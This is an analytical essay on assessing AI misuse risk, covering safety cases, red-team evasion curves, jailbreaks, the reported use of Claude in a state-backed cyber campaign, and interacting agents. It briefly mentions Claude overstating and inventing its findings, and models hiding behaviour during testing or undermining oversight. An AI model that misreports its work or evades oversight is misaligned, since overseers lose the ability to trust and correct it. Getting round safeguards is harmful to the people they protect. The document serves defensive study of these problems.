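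An event tree gives a probability to each step in a chain of events. The National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* (2008) rejected event trees as insufficient by themselves for modelling terrorism. Ezell and colleagues defended the approach in 2010 because they saw "no fundamental difference" between basing probabilities on current knowledge for terrorism and doing so for natural or engineered systems.

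Brown and Cox answered with a series of invented examples. In one, experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood. Unlike an earthquake, an attacker can respond to this forecast. If he knows the ranking, he avoids the top two attacks because the defender will have prepared for them, and the bottom two because they probably won't work. He chooses the middle one, which makes the ranking wrong. If he instead picks whichever attack the experts think is most likely to succeed, any ranking would turn out to be right, even a random one.

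Keeping the analysis secret does not solve the problem. Suppose an attacker can try plan A, with a 30% chance of success, or plan B, with a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, reducing the deaths from it to 100,000, or lightly against both, reducing the deaths from either to 200,000. Plan B looks better for the attacker, so the usual analysis would lead the defender to spend the whole budget on protecting against B. But if the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work, there is a 40% chance that he will learn it won't and switch to A. Protecting against B alone then saves 540,000 lives on average, while protecting against both saves 576,000.

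Brown and Cox recommend hedging, which means choosing the defence with the least bad worst case. If the attacker cannot do the research, however, he chooses B, and hedging by protecting against both plans saves only 480,000 lives, compared with 540,000 for protecting against B alone. A defender who wanted the best average result would hedge only if more than 62.5% sure that the attacker could do the research, and so would still have to estimate the attacker's abilities.

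Their example about past attacks gives the following success rates for two types of attack:

| Attackers | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Type B works about twice as often as type A for both groups. Type A looks more dangerous in the totals only because elite attackers have mostly chosen it. A defender who has only the totals would therefore strengthen the defences against type A. If the new defences push attackers towards type B, each group's success rate roughly doubles.

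The probability of an attack can also be a misleading measure of risk. In the example of plans A and B, an attacker who can research both plans attacks only if he finds one that will work, so the probability of an attack falls from 100% to 72%. Brown and Cox describe this as the lowest risk to the defender. But the defender is worse off, because all of those attacks succeed, and the probability of a successful attack is therefore 72%, compared with 60% when the attacker does no research.

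Ezell objected in a letter that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't prove that other methods would work at full scale. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, replied that analysts cannot consider knowledge they lack, and that a single counterexample refutes a general claim. Both replies are sound, but invented counterexamples cannot show how often the formula misleads in practice, so Ezell's objection about scale still has some merit.

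Ezell also questioned their low opinion of expert judgement. To support it, they cite research by Philip Tetlock, which they summarise as finding that experts' probabilities for political and military events tend to be slightly less useful than random guesses. They also quote an evaluation of a US military research programme for predicting international crises. Simple models that relied mainly on the recent past came close to the programme's targets of 80% accuracy and 70% precision, but such models miss every new outbreak of conflict. A forecast of misuse based on past incidents could likewise perform well until someone tries something new.

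Later reviews fell between the two sides. The National Research Council advised against using probabilistic risk assessment to design security for nuclear weapons sites "at this time", because there was no comprehensive analytical basis for identifying an adversary's possible strategies or their probabilities. It still recommended some of the method's tools for finding vulnerabilities. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) treats adaptive adversaries as a significant challenge for traditional methods, but includes probabilistic risk assessment among the ways to explore how such adversaries interact. It also endorses risk analysis for narrower questions, such as how likely a border detector is to detect a given level of radiation, or which of two investments reduces risk more. Brown and Cox therefore have the better case on the overall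 probability of attack, but their argument does not rule out useful estimates for parts of the problem.

### What engineers can measure

Engineers assessing deliberate misuse of an AI system can measure the resources an attack requires, how long it takes to detect, and how much more someone can do with the system than without it. They can measure these without knowing who will attack or how often.

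To measure the effort and money required, authorised testers try to misuse the system and record their time and spending. If a team succeeds in 40 hours, people with similar skill and information could do the same. Engineers learn less if the team fails, because a different approach might have worked. They also need to repeat the exercise as tools and public knowledge improve.

To measure time to detection, the hospital could have staff stage false emergencies and see how long the pharmacist takes to notice. If the pharmacist notices within ten days, a thief who can take two doses a day gets at most 20. The hospital could not calculate this limit from the safeguard's failure rate. The limit holds only if real thieves are as easy to notice as the staff in the test, and a cautious thief who takes one dose a week might go unnoticed for much longer.

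Measuring the capability an AI system adds requires comparing what an adversary could do with and without it. The hospital could estimate how many doses the nurse could have taken from an ordinary locked cabinet with a paper register. If the number is about the same, the agent has added little to the risk, even if its safeguard often fails. For a chatbot, researchers could give the same task to people with and without access to it, though the result would depend on their skill.

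No test can determine how likely someone is to attempt misuse, which method they will choose, or how often future adversaries will succeed after adapting to the finished safeguard. Engineers have to state these as assumptions and check how much the conclusion changes if the assumptions are wrong.

A safeguard's failure rate is hard to interpret without knowing how people use the model. McDermid, Jia and Habli contrast traditional safety targets, which may allow one unsafe failure in a million operations, with evaluations in which tens of percent of jailbreak attempts succeed. They leave open whether such rates are acceptable, because that depends on the model's use. A 20% failure rate may matter little if the chatbot offers only what a library does, while 0.01% may be far too high if a single success lets someone kill thousands of people.

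## Safety cases that argue against misuse

Habli and colleagues note that some companies that build the most capable AI models have begun to publish preliminary safety cases. Researchers have also drafted templates for arguing that a model is safe from deliberate misuse. The templates rely mainly on two arguments. The inability argument is that a model could not give a malicious user meaningful help even without safeguards. The safeguards argument is that the model could give such help without safeguards, but with them misuse takes so much effort, and the developer responds so quickly, that the remaining risk is low. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) divides safety cases for misuse in much the same way.

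For the hospital's medicine-ordering agent, an inability argument would be that the nurse can steal no more opioids with the agent than she could from a cabinet with a paper register. A safeguards argument would be that the pharmacist would notice her false emergencies before she stole many doses.

### The inability argument

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out an early inability argument in full, for cyberattacks. Its authors worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body now called the AI Security Institute. They chose inability because it is the simplest reason to believe that a system will not do something, and because developers already relied on it, sometimes without saying so.

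The argument begins with the claim that deploying the AI model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The developer splits this claim into one about conventional attacks, which resemble past attacks, and another about novel attacks. For conventional attacks, the developer lists risk models, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. In the template's main example, a technically minded person with no security expertise uses the AI model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The AI model is too dangerous if it lets this person perform as well as a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next level of attacker.

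The developer cannot test this on a real power station, so it uses capture-the-flag challenges instead. The tester hides a string of characters in a computer system, and the contestant has to break in to find it. Suppose non-experts solve 10% of the challenges unaided and apprentices solve 40%. If non-experts solve 15% with the model's help, the developer can claim that the model does not raise them to the apprentices' level, but it cannot claim this if they solve 45%.

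The conclusion depends on several further claims. The challenges have to resemble real attacks, but a developer under commercial pressure may choose ones that its model is bad at. The testers also have to measure the most the model can do. Criminals could connect it to other software or train it further, and a government might have better training data than the testers. Goemans and colleagues recommend that testers try such enhancements themselves until more work brings little improvement, and that developers set cautious pass marks.

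They also advise developers to examine at least the easiest risk models, arguing that an AI model that cannot help with basic attacks is unlikely to help with harder ones. This is reasonable if AI models acquire skills in roughly the order that people do. But a model could fail to help with a basic attack and still be very good at one narrow step of an advanced one, and a developer that tested only the easiest cases would miss that ability.

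Novel attacks are harder to address because developers cannot test for them in advance. The template requires the developer to watch for such attacks after release, revise the safety case when one appears and, if necessary, take the model offline. The safety argument then depends on how fast the developer reacts as well as on what the model can do. Goemans and colleagues point out that an attack could do damage before anyone notices it, and that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product.

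### A trial with novices in a laboratory

Goemans and colleagues warn that inability arguments are less credible without reliable data on how much models help real people. Hong and colleagues (2026) provide some for biology in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In a randomised trial, 153 novices did laboratory tasks that stood in for steps in producing a virus, using either the internet alone or the internet and language models. Of those with the models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without.

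This result only weakly supports an inability argument for novices and the models of mid-2025. The percentages correspond to four or five people in each group, so the trial could have missed a sizeable effect. The group with the models also did better on four of the five tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that the models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4 (plausible range 0.74 to 2.62). The models could therefore have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it. The trial also did not measure how much the models would help an experienced biologist, or how much a model released a year later would help a novice.

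### Where inability now fails

An inability argument that holds for one model may not hold for the next. In early 2025, OpenAI reported that several evaluations placed its models "on the cusp" of its high-risk threshold, and Anthropic said its next model might well need stricter safeguards. Anthropic activated those safeguards that May. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) cites both companies' statements as the reason safeguards need rigorous assessment.

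For cyberattacks, OpenAI's own findings have since ruled out an inability argument for its GPT-6 Astra model. On 7 August 2026, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra had critical cyber capabilities. On 1 September, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it concluded that Astra did have them. "Critical" is a level in the company's Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, and Astra is the first model that OpenAI has placed there. A model reaches this level if it meets either of two conditions:

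- It can find previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-defended critical systems, and develop working attacks on them, without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when someone gives it only a high-level goal.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can write attacks for known flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had disclosed. In expert-led assessments, it also escaped the protections of a hardened web browser and ran commands on the underlying computer.

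These successes are stronger evidence than failures would have been, since one genuine success shows that the model has the capability. OpenAI obtained the reported benchmark results with the access it plans to give defenders, not with the product's default settings. The results therefore don't show what an ordinary customer could make Astra do, but they are appropriate evidence about inability, which concerns what the model can do without its safeguards.

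The finding covers only cyberattacks. A developer could still argue that its model is incapable of another kind of harm, and Goemans and colleagues expect a full safety case to contain a separate argument for each kind. The case would also have to show that individually acceptable risks do not add up to an unacceptable total.

### The safeguards argument

Once a model has a dangerous capability, the developer has to show that its safeguards are good enough. Clymer and colleagues, who include staff of the AI Security Institute, wrote an example safety case for a hypothetical company whose AI assistant would be dangerous without safeguards. The company claims that the assistant does not raise expected harm, such as deaths per year, above a threshold. The institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes the example as one way, though not the only one, to connect tests of safeguards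 with decisions about release.

The company trains the assistant to refuse dangerous requests and verifies customers' identities. It uses classifier models to screen requests and answers. It bans repeat offenders and reports the worst of them to the authorities. It also pays people who report jailbreaks, and it updates its models every 24 hours to block new ones.

To find out how much work these measures create, the company assembles a red team, a group of people who try to defeat the safeguards. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what a malicious user would need to ask. The red team tries to get the assistant to answer them, and graders score each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the assistant would be without safeguards). Each member's results form a curve relating hours of effort to the number of requests fulfilled.

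Banning red-team members would interrupt the exercise. The company therefore tells them when it would have banned them and increases their recorded time by the hours they would have needed to get a new account. A separate team measures how long getting a new account takes.

The curves are useful only if the red team is at least as capable as the people it represents. Clymer and colleagues propose that the company hire skilled contractors, pay them more when they succeed and replace those who do much worse than the rest. The contractors should not own shares in the company, because shareholders would profit from a release. They should also have access to whatever real attackers could use, including jailbreaks sold on the black market.

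### From hours of effort to risk

The company then estimates whether the extra work would put people off. Clymer and colleagues consider novices, who have little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and count only attempts that last longer than two weeks. The annual risk is:

Risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here *a* is the expected number of attempts a year and *D* is the expected damage if one succeeds. The function *p(t)* is the chance that someone succeeds after spending time *t*, and *f(t)* describes how long people are willing to keep trying. The integral averages the chance of success over people who give up at different times. The company calculates the risk with and without the assistant, and the difference is the risk that the assistant adds, called the "uplift".

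The model treats safeguards as a delay. A person who can use *Q* answers a day needs *r/Q* days to get and use *r* answers without safeguards. With safeguards, they need *r/Q + E(r)* days, where *E(r)* is the evasion time that the company estimated from the red team's results. The model assumes that the person is then as likely to succeed as they would have been after *r/Q* days without safeguards.

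Suppose there are ten attempts a year, and that eight people give up after 20 days and two after 60. The following table uses invented chances of success and assumes that each day of useful help requires two more days of evading safeguards.

| | Attempts a year | No assistant | Assistant without safeguards | Assistant with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who spend 20 days | 8 | 0% | 2% | 0% |
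| People who spend 60 days | 2 | 1% | 10% | 2% |
| Expected successes a year | | 0.02 | 0.36 | 0.04 |

With safeguards, someone who spends 60 days gets only 20 days' worth of help, so their chance of success falls from 10% to 2%. Someone who spends 20 days gets less than a week's worth, which is too little to succeed. Safeguards therefore reduce the successes the assistant would add from 0.34 a year, or about one every three years, to 0.02 a year, or one every 50 years. If each success killed 1,000 people, the assistant with safeguards would still add 20 expected deaths a year, which the company would have to compare with its threshold.

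The calculation shows how the result depends on each assumption, so a critic can see which estimate to dispute. For example, doubling the number of attempts doubles the uplift, and Brown and Cox's objections to forecasting attacks apply to the estimated number of attempts. Clymer and colleagues call their version a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but consider it generally more helpful than no model. Goemans and colleagues preferred a threshold in words because a number would suggest more rigour than the available methods support.

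### Responding in time

Many more people try to defeat the safeguards after release than before it. Clymer and colleagues therefore add three policies. The company releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below the threshold. It keeps the red team working after release. If the company predicts from the team's results that the risk will exceed the threshold, it fixes the safeguards or restricts access within one month.

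To check whether responding within a month is fast enough, the paper simulates the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak, a method that makes the assistant answer any question as if it had no safeguards. In this example, the risk took three months to pass the threshold, because a novice needs time to turn answers into harm. A company that responded within one month would therefore have had two months to spare.

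Clymer and colleagues describe the one-month limit as arbitrary, and the three-month figure depends on the parameters they chose for the example. In the table above, a one-month response would come too late for someone who started on the day the jailbreak appeared and needed only 20 days. The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people attempt misuse or when they start, although someone who had been waiting for a jailbreak would start at once. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is hard to make for harms that require only a few requests or a few days, and they leave those cases for future work.

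### Attackers outside the safety case

The example case also rests on the claim that the assistant can add serious risk only by helping novices along one particular route. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a campaign that shows how much this claim can leave out. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude against about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work. The company detected the activity in mid-September 2025, and over the next ten days it investigated, banned the accounts and notified victims.

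The safeguards therefore limited the campaign but did not prevent it. A safety case about novices with less than $30,000 would not have covered a state-sponsored group, so the campaign would not have refuted it. The account does not establish how much uplift Claude provided, because the group might have done much of the same work without it. Anthropic also reported that Claude overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, which would have reduced its value to the group. The information comes from the company whose product the attackers used, and it does not cover campaigns that the company failed to notice.

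### The safeguards on Astra

OpenAI protects Astra against misuse with trained refusals, classifiers and detection after the fact. In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also refuses a wider range of requests from accounts it considers risky. Only a small group of testers gets the most advanced cyber capabilities at first, and defenders are to get wider access later. OpenAI judges that these measures sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm.

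A refusal rate cannot replace the red team's curves in Clymer and colleagues' calculation because it does not show how long an attacker needs to succeed. If attempts were independent, an attacker facing a 91.5% refusal rate would have about an even chance of getting past the model's own refusals within eight attempts, but would still have to get past the classifiers. One set of tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) comes closer to what the calculation requires. In these tests, the attacker adapts to Astra's answers over several turns, and Astra passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of a set number of attacks. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than earlier models. It ran the tests without the production safeguards, so they measure only one layer of protection.

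Stricter safeguards can also hinder honest users. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI warned the system may mistake legitimate activity for misuse and slow or stop it, even if the work is unrelated to cybersecurity. A developer that counts only the harm its safeguards prevent could keep tightening them until the product was of little use to defenders.

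### York's criticism and the BIG argument

The inability and safeguards arguments concern upstream safety, because they start from what a model can do rather than from a particular deployment. Habli and colleagues at the University of York object that a model cannot cause harm by itself. A model can help a non-expert make a biological weapon, for example, only if there is a non-expert who wants to hurt people and can obtain what the weapon requires.

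The company that built the language model inside the hospital's medicine-ordering agent could have excellent evidence that nobody can use the model to make a weapon. That evidence would not help the hospital decide whether a nurse could use the agent to steal opioids, because that depends on the badge, the emergency rule and the locked cabinet.

Their alternative is the BIG argument, which stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. It is balanced because it weighs safety against other values, such as privacy and fairness. It is integrated because it connects technical claims with social and ethical ones. It is grounded because it keeps established safety practices, such as starting from hazards. The full safety case links four arguments:

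- An ethical argument considers who benefits, who bears the risk and whether the trade-offs are just.
- A system argument covers the whole system in its setting, and follows the York group's SACE process.
- A third argument covers any model trained for a specific purpose, and follows AMLAS, their process for learned components.
- The last covers any general-purpose model, including its dangerous capabilities and the safeguards on them.

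For the ward, the system argument would cover the cabinet and the emergency rule. The ethical argument would cover whether it is fair to monitor every nurse to catch one thief, and whether patients might wait longer for urgent medicine as a result. The company's evidence about weapons would go into the argument about the general-purpose model.

Defenders of upstream safety cases can reply that some capabilities are dangerous in any context. A model that can break into well-defended systems is dangerous whether a criminal reaches it through a chatbot or a programming tool. Habli and colleagues agree that some capabilities are concerning regardless of context, such as hiding behaviour during testing or undermining oversight. They compare a dangerous capability to a common-cause failure, because one model may be used in many products. They want developers to ensure, with high confidence, that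 models do not behave in these ways, and then to assess the risk once the deployment is known.

This approach works less well for capabilities that people can misuse. OpenAI could train Astra not to deceive its testers without making it less useful, but it cannot remove Astra's ability to find unknown flaws without taking away something defenders want. The company therefore has to decide who gets access, which depends on context.

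York's criticism applies less to the safeguards argument than to a test of capability alone. Clymer and colleagues' calculation includes how many people make an attempt, how long they persist and how much damage they would do. Even the inability template specifies an attacker and a target, and Goemans and colleagues expect a real safety case to describe the deployment in more detail. But both arguments describe the attackers in much more detail than the product or organisation through which they would reach the model.

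The BIG argument includes misuse in the safety case, but it doesn't offer a new way to measure how much effort an adversary would need. Most of the worked examples concern accidents, fairness or clinical practice. One that involves adversaries describes a joint British and American test in which jailbreaks led Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to assist with potentially harmful requests. A hospital that adopted the BIG argument would still need something like a red team to find out how easily the nurse could steal.

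### Defeaters

A defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence in a safety case supports a claim. If the hospital claims that the pharmacist notices false emergencies within ten days, one defeater is that the pharmacist was on holiday for half of the test. Goemans and colleagues list eight defeaters for their own template, including the developer's reluctance to withdraw a product and attackers' access to better training data.

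Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, worry that developers who write their own safety cases will tend to find what they hope to find. They recommend that after the team has looked for weaknesses itself, other people should attack the argument, first colleagues from elsewhere in the company and then outsiders. They cite a practitioner's report that an external review of a missile defence system found a risk of accidental launch.

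They also published a checklist of 19 kinds of defeater, sorted into four groups, for inability arguments about cyberattacks. The table paraphrases one entry from each group.

| Group | Question for the developer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fallacious reasoning | Do key terms keep the same meaning throughout? | "Uplift" has a stricter meaning in the main claim than in the claims that support it |
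| Uncertainty about the future | Have you considered the full range of people who might misuse the system? | The team adds insiders, organised criminals and unskilled but persistent attackers |
| Completeness | Are the assumptions of separate safety cases compatible? | The team compares the safety case for the AI with the one for the infrastructure around it |
| Cognitive biases | Have you looked for evidence against your claim? | The team notices that its test tasks are unusually hard and chooses easier ones |

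The entry about insiders could have led the hospital's team to consider the nurse. But the checklist can only prompt people to look, and a team keen to release its product could answer every question too generously. Barrett and colleagues therefore want outsiders to take part as well.

They also tried to estimate how likely the template's eight defeaters are to hold. They used 50 simulated experts, all copies of GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, with different professional roles. The panel gave a 71% chance that cyber risks could outpace monitoring and a 67% chance that developers would have incentives against shutting a model down. These numbers deserve little weight. Repeated runs produced similar estimates, but copies of one model can all make the same mistake. The estimates also ignore whatever the developer might do to fix the problems.

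More usefully, Barrett and colleagues show how doubts accumulate. They examined a fragment of the cyber argument meant to show that the developer can detect a new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days. The fragment has seven components. If all seven have to hold and are independent, the developer needs about 99.3% confidence in each to reach 95% confidence in the whole. For illustration, they assigned confidences of 60%, 90% and 80% to three of the claims in the fragment, which multiply to only 43%, before any doubts about the other components.

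A developer could strengthen a claim with two separate lines of evidence, so that it still holds if one fails. This is difficult for novel attacks. The developer promises to monitor for them because it cannot predict them, but that unpredictability also makes it hard to estimate how often monitoring will miss one. Barrett and colleagues suggest relying more on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand attacks that nobody foresaw.

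### Open-weight models

Some developers publish a model's weights, so that anyone can run the model on their own computers. Users of these open-weight models can skip the classifiers and retrain the model until it stops refusing. The developer cannot ban them or patch the copies they have downloaded. Goemans and colleagues point out that the developer also cannot effectively take the model offline, because people can copy it and pass it on.

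Publishing the weights therefore undermines nearly every part of the safeguards argument. To evade the safeguards, an attacker needs roughly as long as it takes to remove them once, or to download a version from which somebody else has already removed them. The promise to respond within a month no longer offers any protection. Clymer and colleagues leave open-weight models out of their example, which assumes that no outsider is likely to be both willing and able to remove the safeguards. Theft of the weights would invalidate the same assumption for a closed model, which is one reason to protect them. OpenAI, for example, encrypts its stored copies of Astra.

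An inability argument is still possible for an open-weight model, but it has to meet a higher standard because testers need to consider what people could do with the model after retraining it and connecting it to better tools, for as long as copies exist. Any developer can revise its safety case when circumstances change. If the revised case fails, a company that runs a closed model can restrict access, but the publisher of an open-weight model cannot withdraw it.

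Developers can try to make a model unable to help with misuse by keeping dangerous material out of its training data. Clymer and colleagues consider it an open question how well this works, because much dangerous knowledge also has legitimate uses. Developers can also try to erase specific knowledge after training, which is called unlearning, but researchers have shown that people can get around current unlearning methods.

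A publisher can also argue that an open-weight model makes society more resilient, for example by helping defenders find and repair flaws in critical infrastructure. In Clymer and colleagues' formula, greater resilience would reduce either the chance that an attack succeeds or the damage it does. The publisher would have to show that defenders benefit enough, and soon enough, to outweigh the help the model gives attackers.

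Open-weight models also affect safety cases for closed ones, because uplift depends on what people could do without the closed model. Suppose someone publishes an open-weight model as capable as the assistant in the invented calculation would be without safeguards. The expected number of successful attacks without the assistant then rises from 0.02 to 0.36 a year. The assistant now adds almost nothing to the risk, so it easily meets an uplift threshold, even though people face 18 times as much risk as before. A threshold for each developer's contribution cannot limit the total risk. It can also miss harm caused by someone who combines help from several models, each of which provides only a small part.

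## Why safe agents can form an unsafe system

A person can do harm by getting a little help from each of several models, even if every developer has correctly judged its own model acceptable. Agents that passed separate assessments can also cause harm by accident when they begin to affect one another. In both cases, the assessors' mistake is to infer that the whole system is safe because each part is.

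### The inference that fails

Assessors establish an agent's safety only for a stated context. If they show that agent A is safe in context C and that agent B is safe in context C, it does not follow that A and B are safe together in C. Once both are running, each is part of the other's context, so neither assessment, though correct, covers the conditions that now apply.

An assessor could try to avoid the problem by requiring each agent to be safe in every context, but few useful agents would pass. For example, an agent that orders supplies for a ward can't keep it stocked if the wholesaler stops delivering.

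*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) gives a minimal formal example. One agent has capability *u₁*, another has capability *u₂*, and a forbidden result *f* requires both, so neither agent can reach *f* alone but the pair can. In a hospital, for example, one agent might read patients' records but be unable to contact anyone outside, while another can send emails but cannot open the records. If staff connect the two, confidential records can be emailed outside the hospital.

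Spera concedes that the mathematics is not new and that security specialists have studied such combinations for decades. He reports that 42.6% of the multi-tool tasks he examined in public benchmarks included a step that needs several capabilities at once. Such a step can be harmless; in his own example, booking a flight requires both a price and a visa check. The figure therefore shows that these combinations are common but does not measure how often they are dangerous. A provisional patent covers Spera's method, which gives him a commercial interest in the subject.

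Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, likewise conclude that agents proven safe on their own can behave unsafely in a group.

Spera's example depends on the pair gaining a new ability. Agents can also cause harm through their responses to one another, even when the group gains no new ability. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) point out in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* that well-behaved components do not always produce a good overall result, so people have to judge the effects at the level of the whole system.

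### Twenty hospitals and one supplier

In the hypothetical antibiotic shortage, agents at several hospitals ordered extra stock during a delay, which made the delay worse. A short calculation shows how many agents it takes to have this effect.

Suppose twenty hospitals each use 10 units of the antibiotic a day, or 200 in all, and their supplier makes 220 a day. Each hospital keeps five days' stock in reserve. Its agent follows the seemingly prudent rule of ordering two extra days' stock for every day of delay the supplier reports.

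One hospital's assessor tests the agent while the other nineteen hospitals order their usual 10 units a day. The supplier reports a one-day delay, and the agent orders 20 extra units. The supplier needs 20/220 of a day, or 0.09 days, to make them, so later orders wait about two hours longer. The agent responds by ordering about two more units, and the delay settles at 1.1 days. The reserve easily covers this, so the agent passes. The assessors at the other nineteen hospitals run the same test and reach the same correct conclusion.

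Then all twenty hospitals switch on their agents. A one-day delay now leads the agents to order 400 extra units, which take the supplier 1.8 days to make. The agents respond to this added delay by ordering another 727 units, which adds 3.3 days, and the next round of orders adds 6.0 days. The total delay passes the five-day reserve in the second round and reaches 12 days in the third.

In general, let *n* be the number of agents using the rule, *u* each hospital's daily use, *k* the days of extra stock ordered for each day of delay, and *S* the supplier's daily output. Each day of delay then causes *r* further days, where:

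r = n × u × k / S

If *r* is below 1, each round of extra orders is smaller than the last, and a one-day delay settles at 1/(1 − *r*) days. If *r* is above 1, the delay keeps growing. With the hospitals' numbers, *r* is 20*n*/220, or *n*/11, so the threshold is 11 agents.

| Agents using the rule | Further delay caused by each day of delay | Result of a one-day delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 days | Settles at 1.1 days |
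| 8 | 0.73 days | Settles at 3.7 days |
| 10 | 0.91 days | Settles at 11 days |
| 11 | 1 day | Grows by one day in every round |
| 20 | 1.82 days | Reaches 12 days in the third round and keeps growing |

Patients could be harmed before the threshold is reached. With nine agents, the delay levels off at 5.5 days, which is longer than the reserve lasts.

The calculation assumes that every agent receives the supplier's report at the same moment and reacts at once, that no agent cancels an order, and that no hospital runs out of money or shelf space. It also ignores the supplier's spare capacity of 20 units a day, which would clear 140 of the 400 extra units if a week passed between rounds. The first round would still add about 1.2 days. A real supplier might also ration its customers or telephone them. Predicting the behaviour of a more realistic group is a separate and harder problem.

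*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) argues that a system's safety depends mainly on the pattern of interaction among its agents rather than on the properties of each agent. The hospital example supports only part of this claim. The number of agents that share the supplier matters, but splitting the hospitals evenly between two suppliers that make 110 units each would leave *r* unchanged. Changing each agent's rule would help a great deal. If every agent ordered half a day's extra stock for each day of delay, *r* would fall to 0.45, and a one-day delay would settle at 1.8 days with all twenty agents running.

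### Assume-guarantee reasoning

The half-day rule protects a hospital only if most of the other hospitals adopt it too. Engineers can state and check such dependencies using a method called assume-guarantee reasoning. They give each component a contract that specifies what the component needs from its surroundings (the assumption) and what it will do as long as the assumption is true (the guarantee).

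*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) applies the method to agents built on language models. In one example, the assumption is that a policy service provides valid authorisation, and the guarantee is that the agent issues refunds only within the authorised limit. Formally, a component *M* meets the contract (*A*, *G*) if each of its possible behaviours either satisfies *G* or occurs when *A* is false. The refund agent could therefore pay out far too much without breaching its contract if the policy service gave it an invalid authorisation.

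For this reason, engineers also have to show that the rest of the system makes each assumption true. *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) uses the standard notation ⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩, which means that any system that contains *M* and satisfies *A* also satisfies the property *P*. The simplest rule for two components is:

If ⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨P⟩ and ⟨true⟩ M₂ ⟨A⟩, then ⟨true⟩ M₁ ∥ M₂ ⟨P⟩

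If *M₁* ensures *P* whenever *A* holds, and *M₂* ensures *A* without any assumptions, then the two running together ensure *P*. This makes the failed inference valid, because someone has now checked how each component affects the other's context.

*Compositional Reasoning for Architectural Models* (2016), a set of slides from the avionics company Rockwell Collins, gives a numerical example. Components A and B each assume an input below 20. A guarantees an output below twice its input, and B guarantees an output below its input plus 15. Component C adds two numbers. The whole system assumes an input below 10 and must guarantee an output below 50.

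Suppose A and B both receive the system's input, and C adds their outputs. A's output is below 20 and B's is below 25, so the total is below 45 and the guarantee holds. Now suppose B receives A's output instead. B's assumption is still true, but its output can approach 35, and the total can approach 55. The components and their contracts are the same as before, but the system no longer meets its guarantee. (If every value is a whole number, the highest possible total is 48 and the guarantee survives, so even the type of number belongs in the contract.)

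In the hospitals' original tests, each assessor assumed that the other hospitals' orders would not depend on the delay. If the assessors had written this assumption down, they could have seen that their own agents made it false for the other hospitals. A better contract would have each agent guarantee to order no more than half a day's extra stock for each day of delay. Each assessor could check this without access to the other hospitals' agents. The contract also leaves some margin for breaches. If five of the twenty agents kept the old rule, a one-day delay would settle at 4.9 days, just within the reserve, but with six it would settle at 7.3 days.

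Contracts are more difficult when the dependence is circular. Suppose a hospital's agent guarantees to pay if the supplier ships the medicine, and the supplier's agent guarantees to ship it if the hospital pays. Both agents can wait forever without breaching their contracts, so an engineer would be wrong to use each guarantee to justify the other and conclude that the medicine will arrive. Rushby (2001), in *Modular Certification*, warns that this kind of reasoning may be unsound, but points to a rule by Kenneth McMillan that makes some circular arguments valid. *Compositional Synthesis via a Convex Parameterization of Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2020) adds that designing contracts, especially circular ones, is much harder than using existing ones.

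### The Flash Crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell and recovered extraordinarily fast, partly because of how automated trading programs responded to one another. Staff of two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated. They released their final findings that September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. The account below follows the edited summary of those findings in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

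Markets were already falling that afternoon because of the European debt crisis. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index) worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. This rule slows sales when few people are trading, which can look cautious, but it relies on the assumption that heavy trading means plenty of willing buyers.

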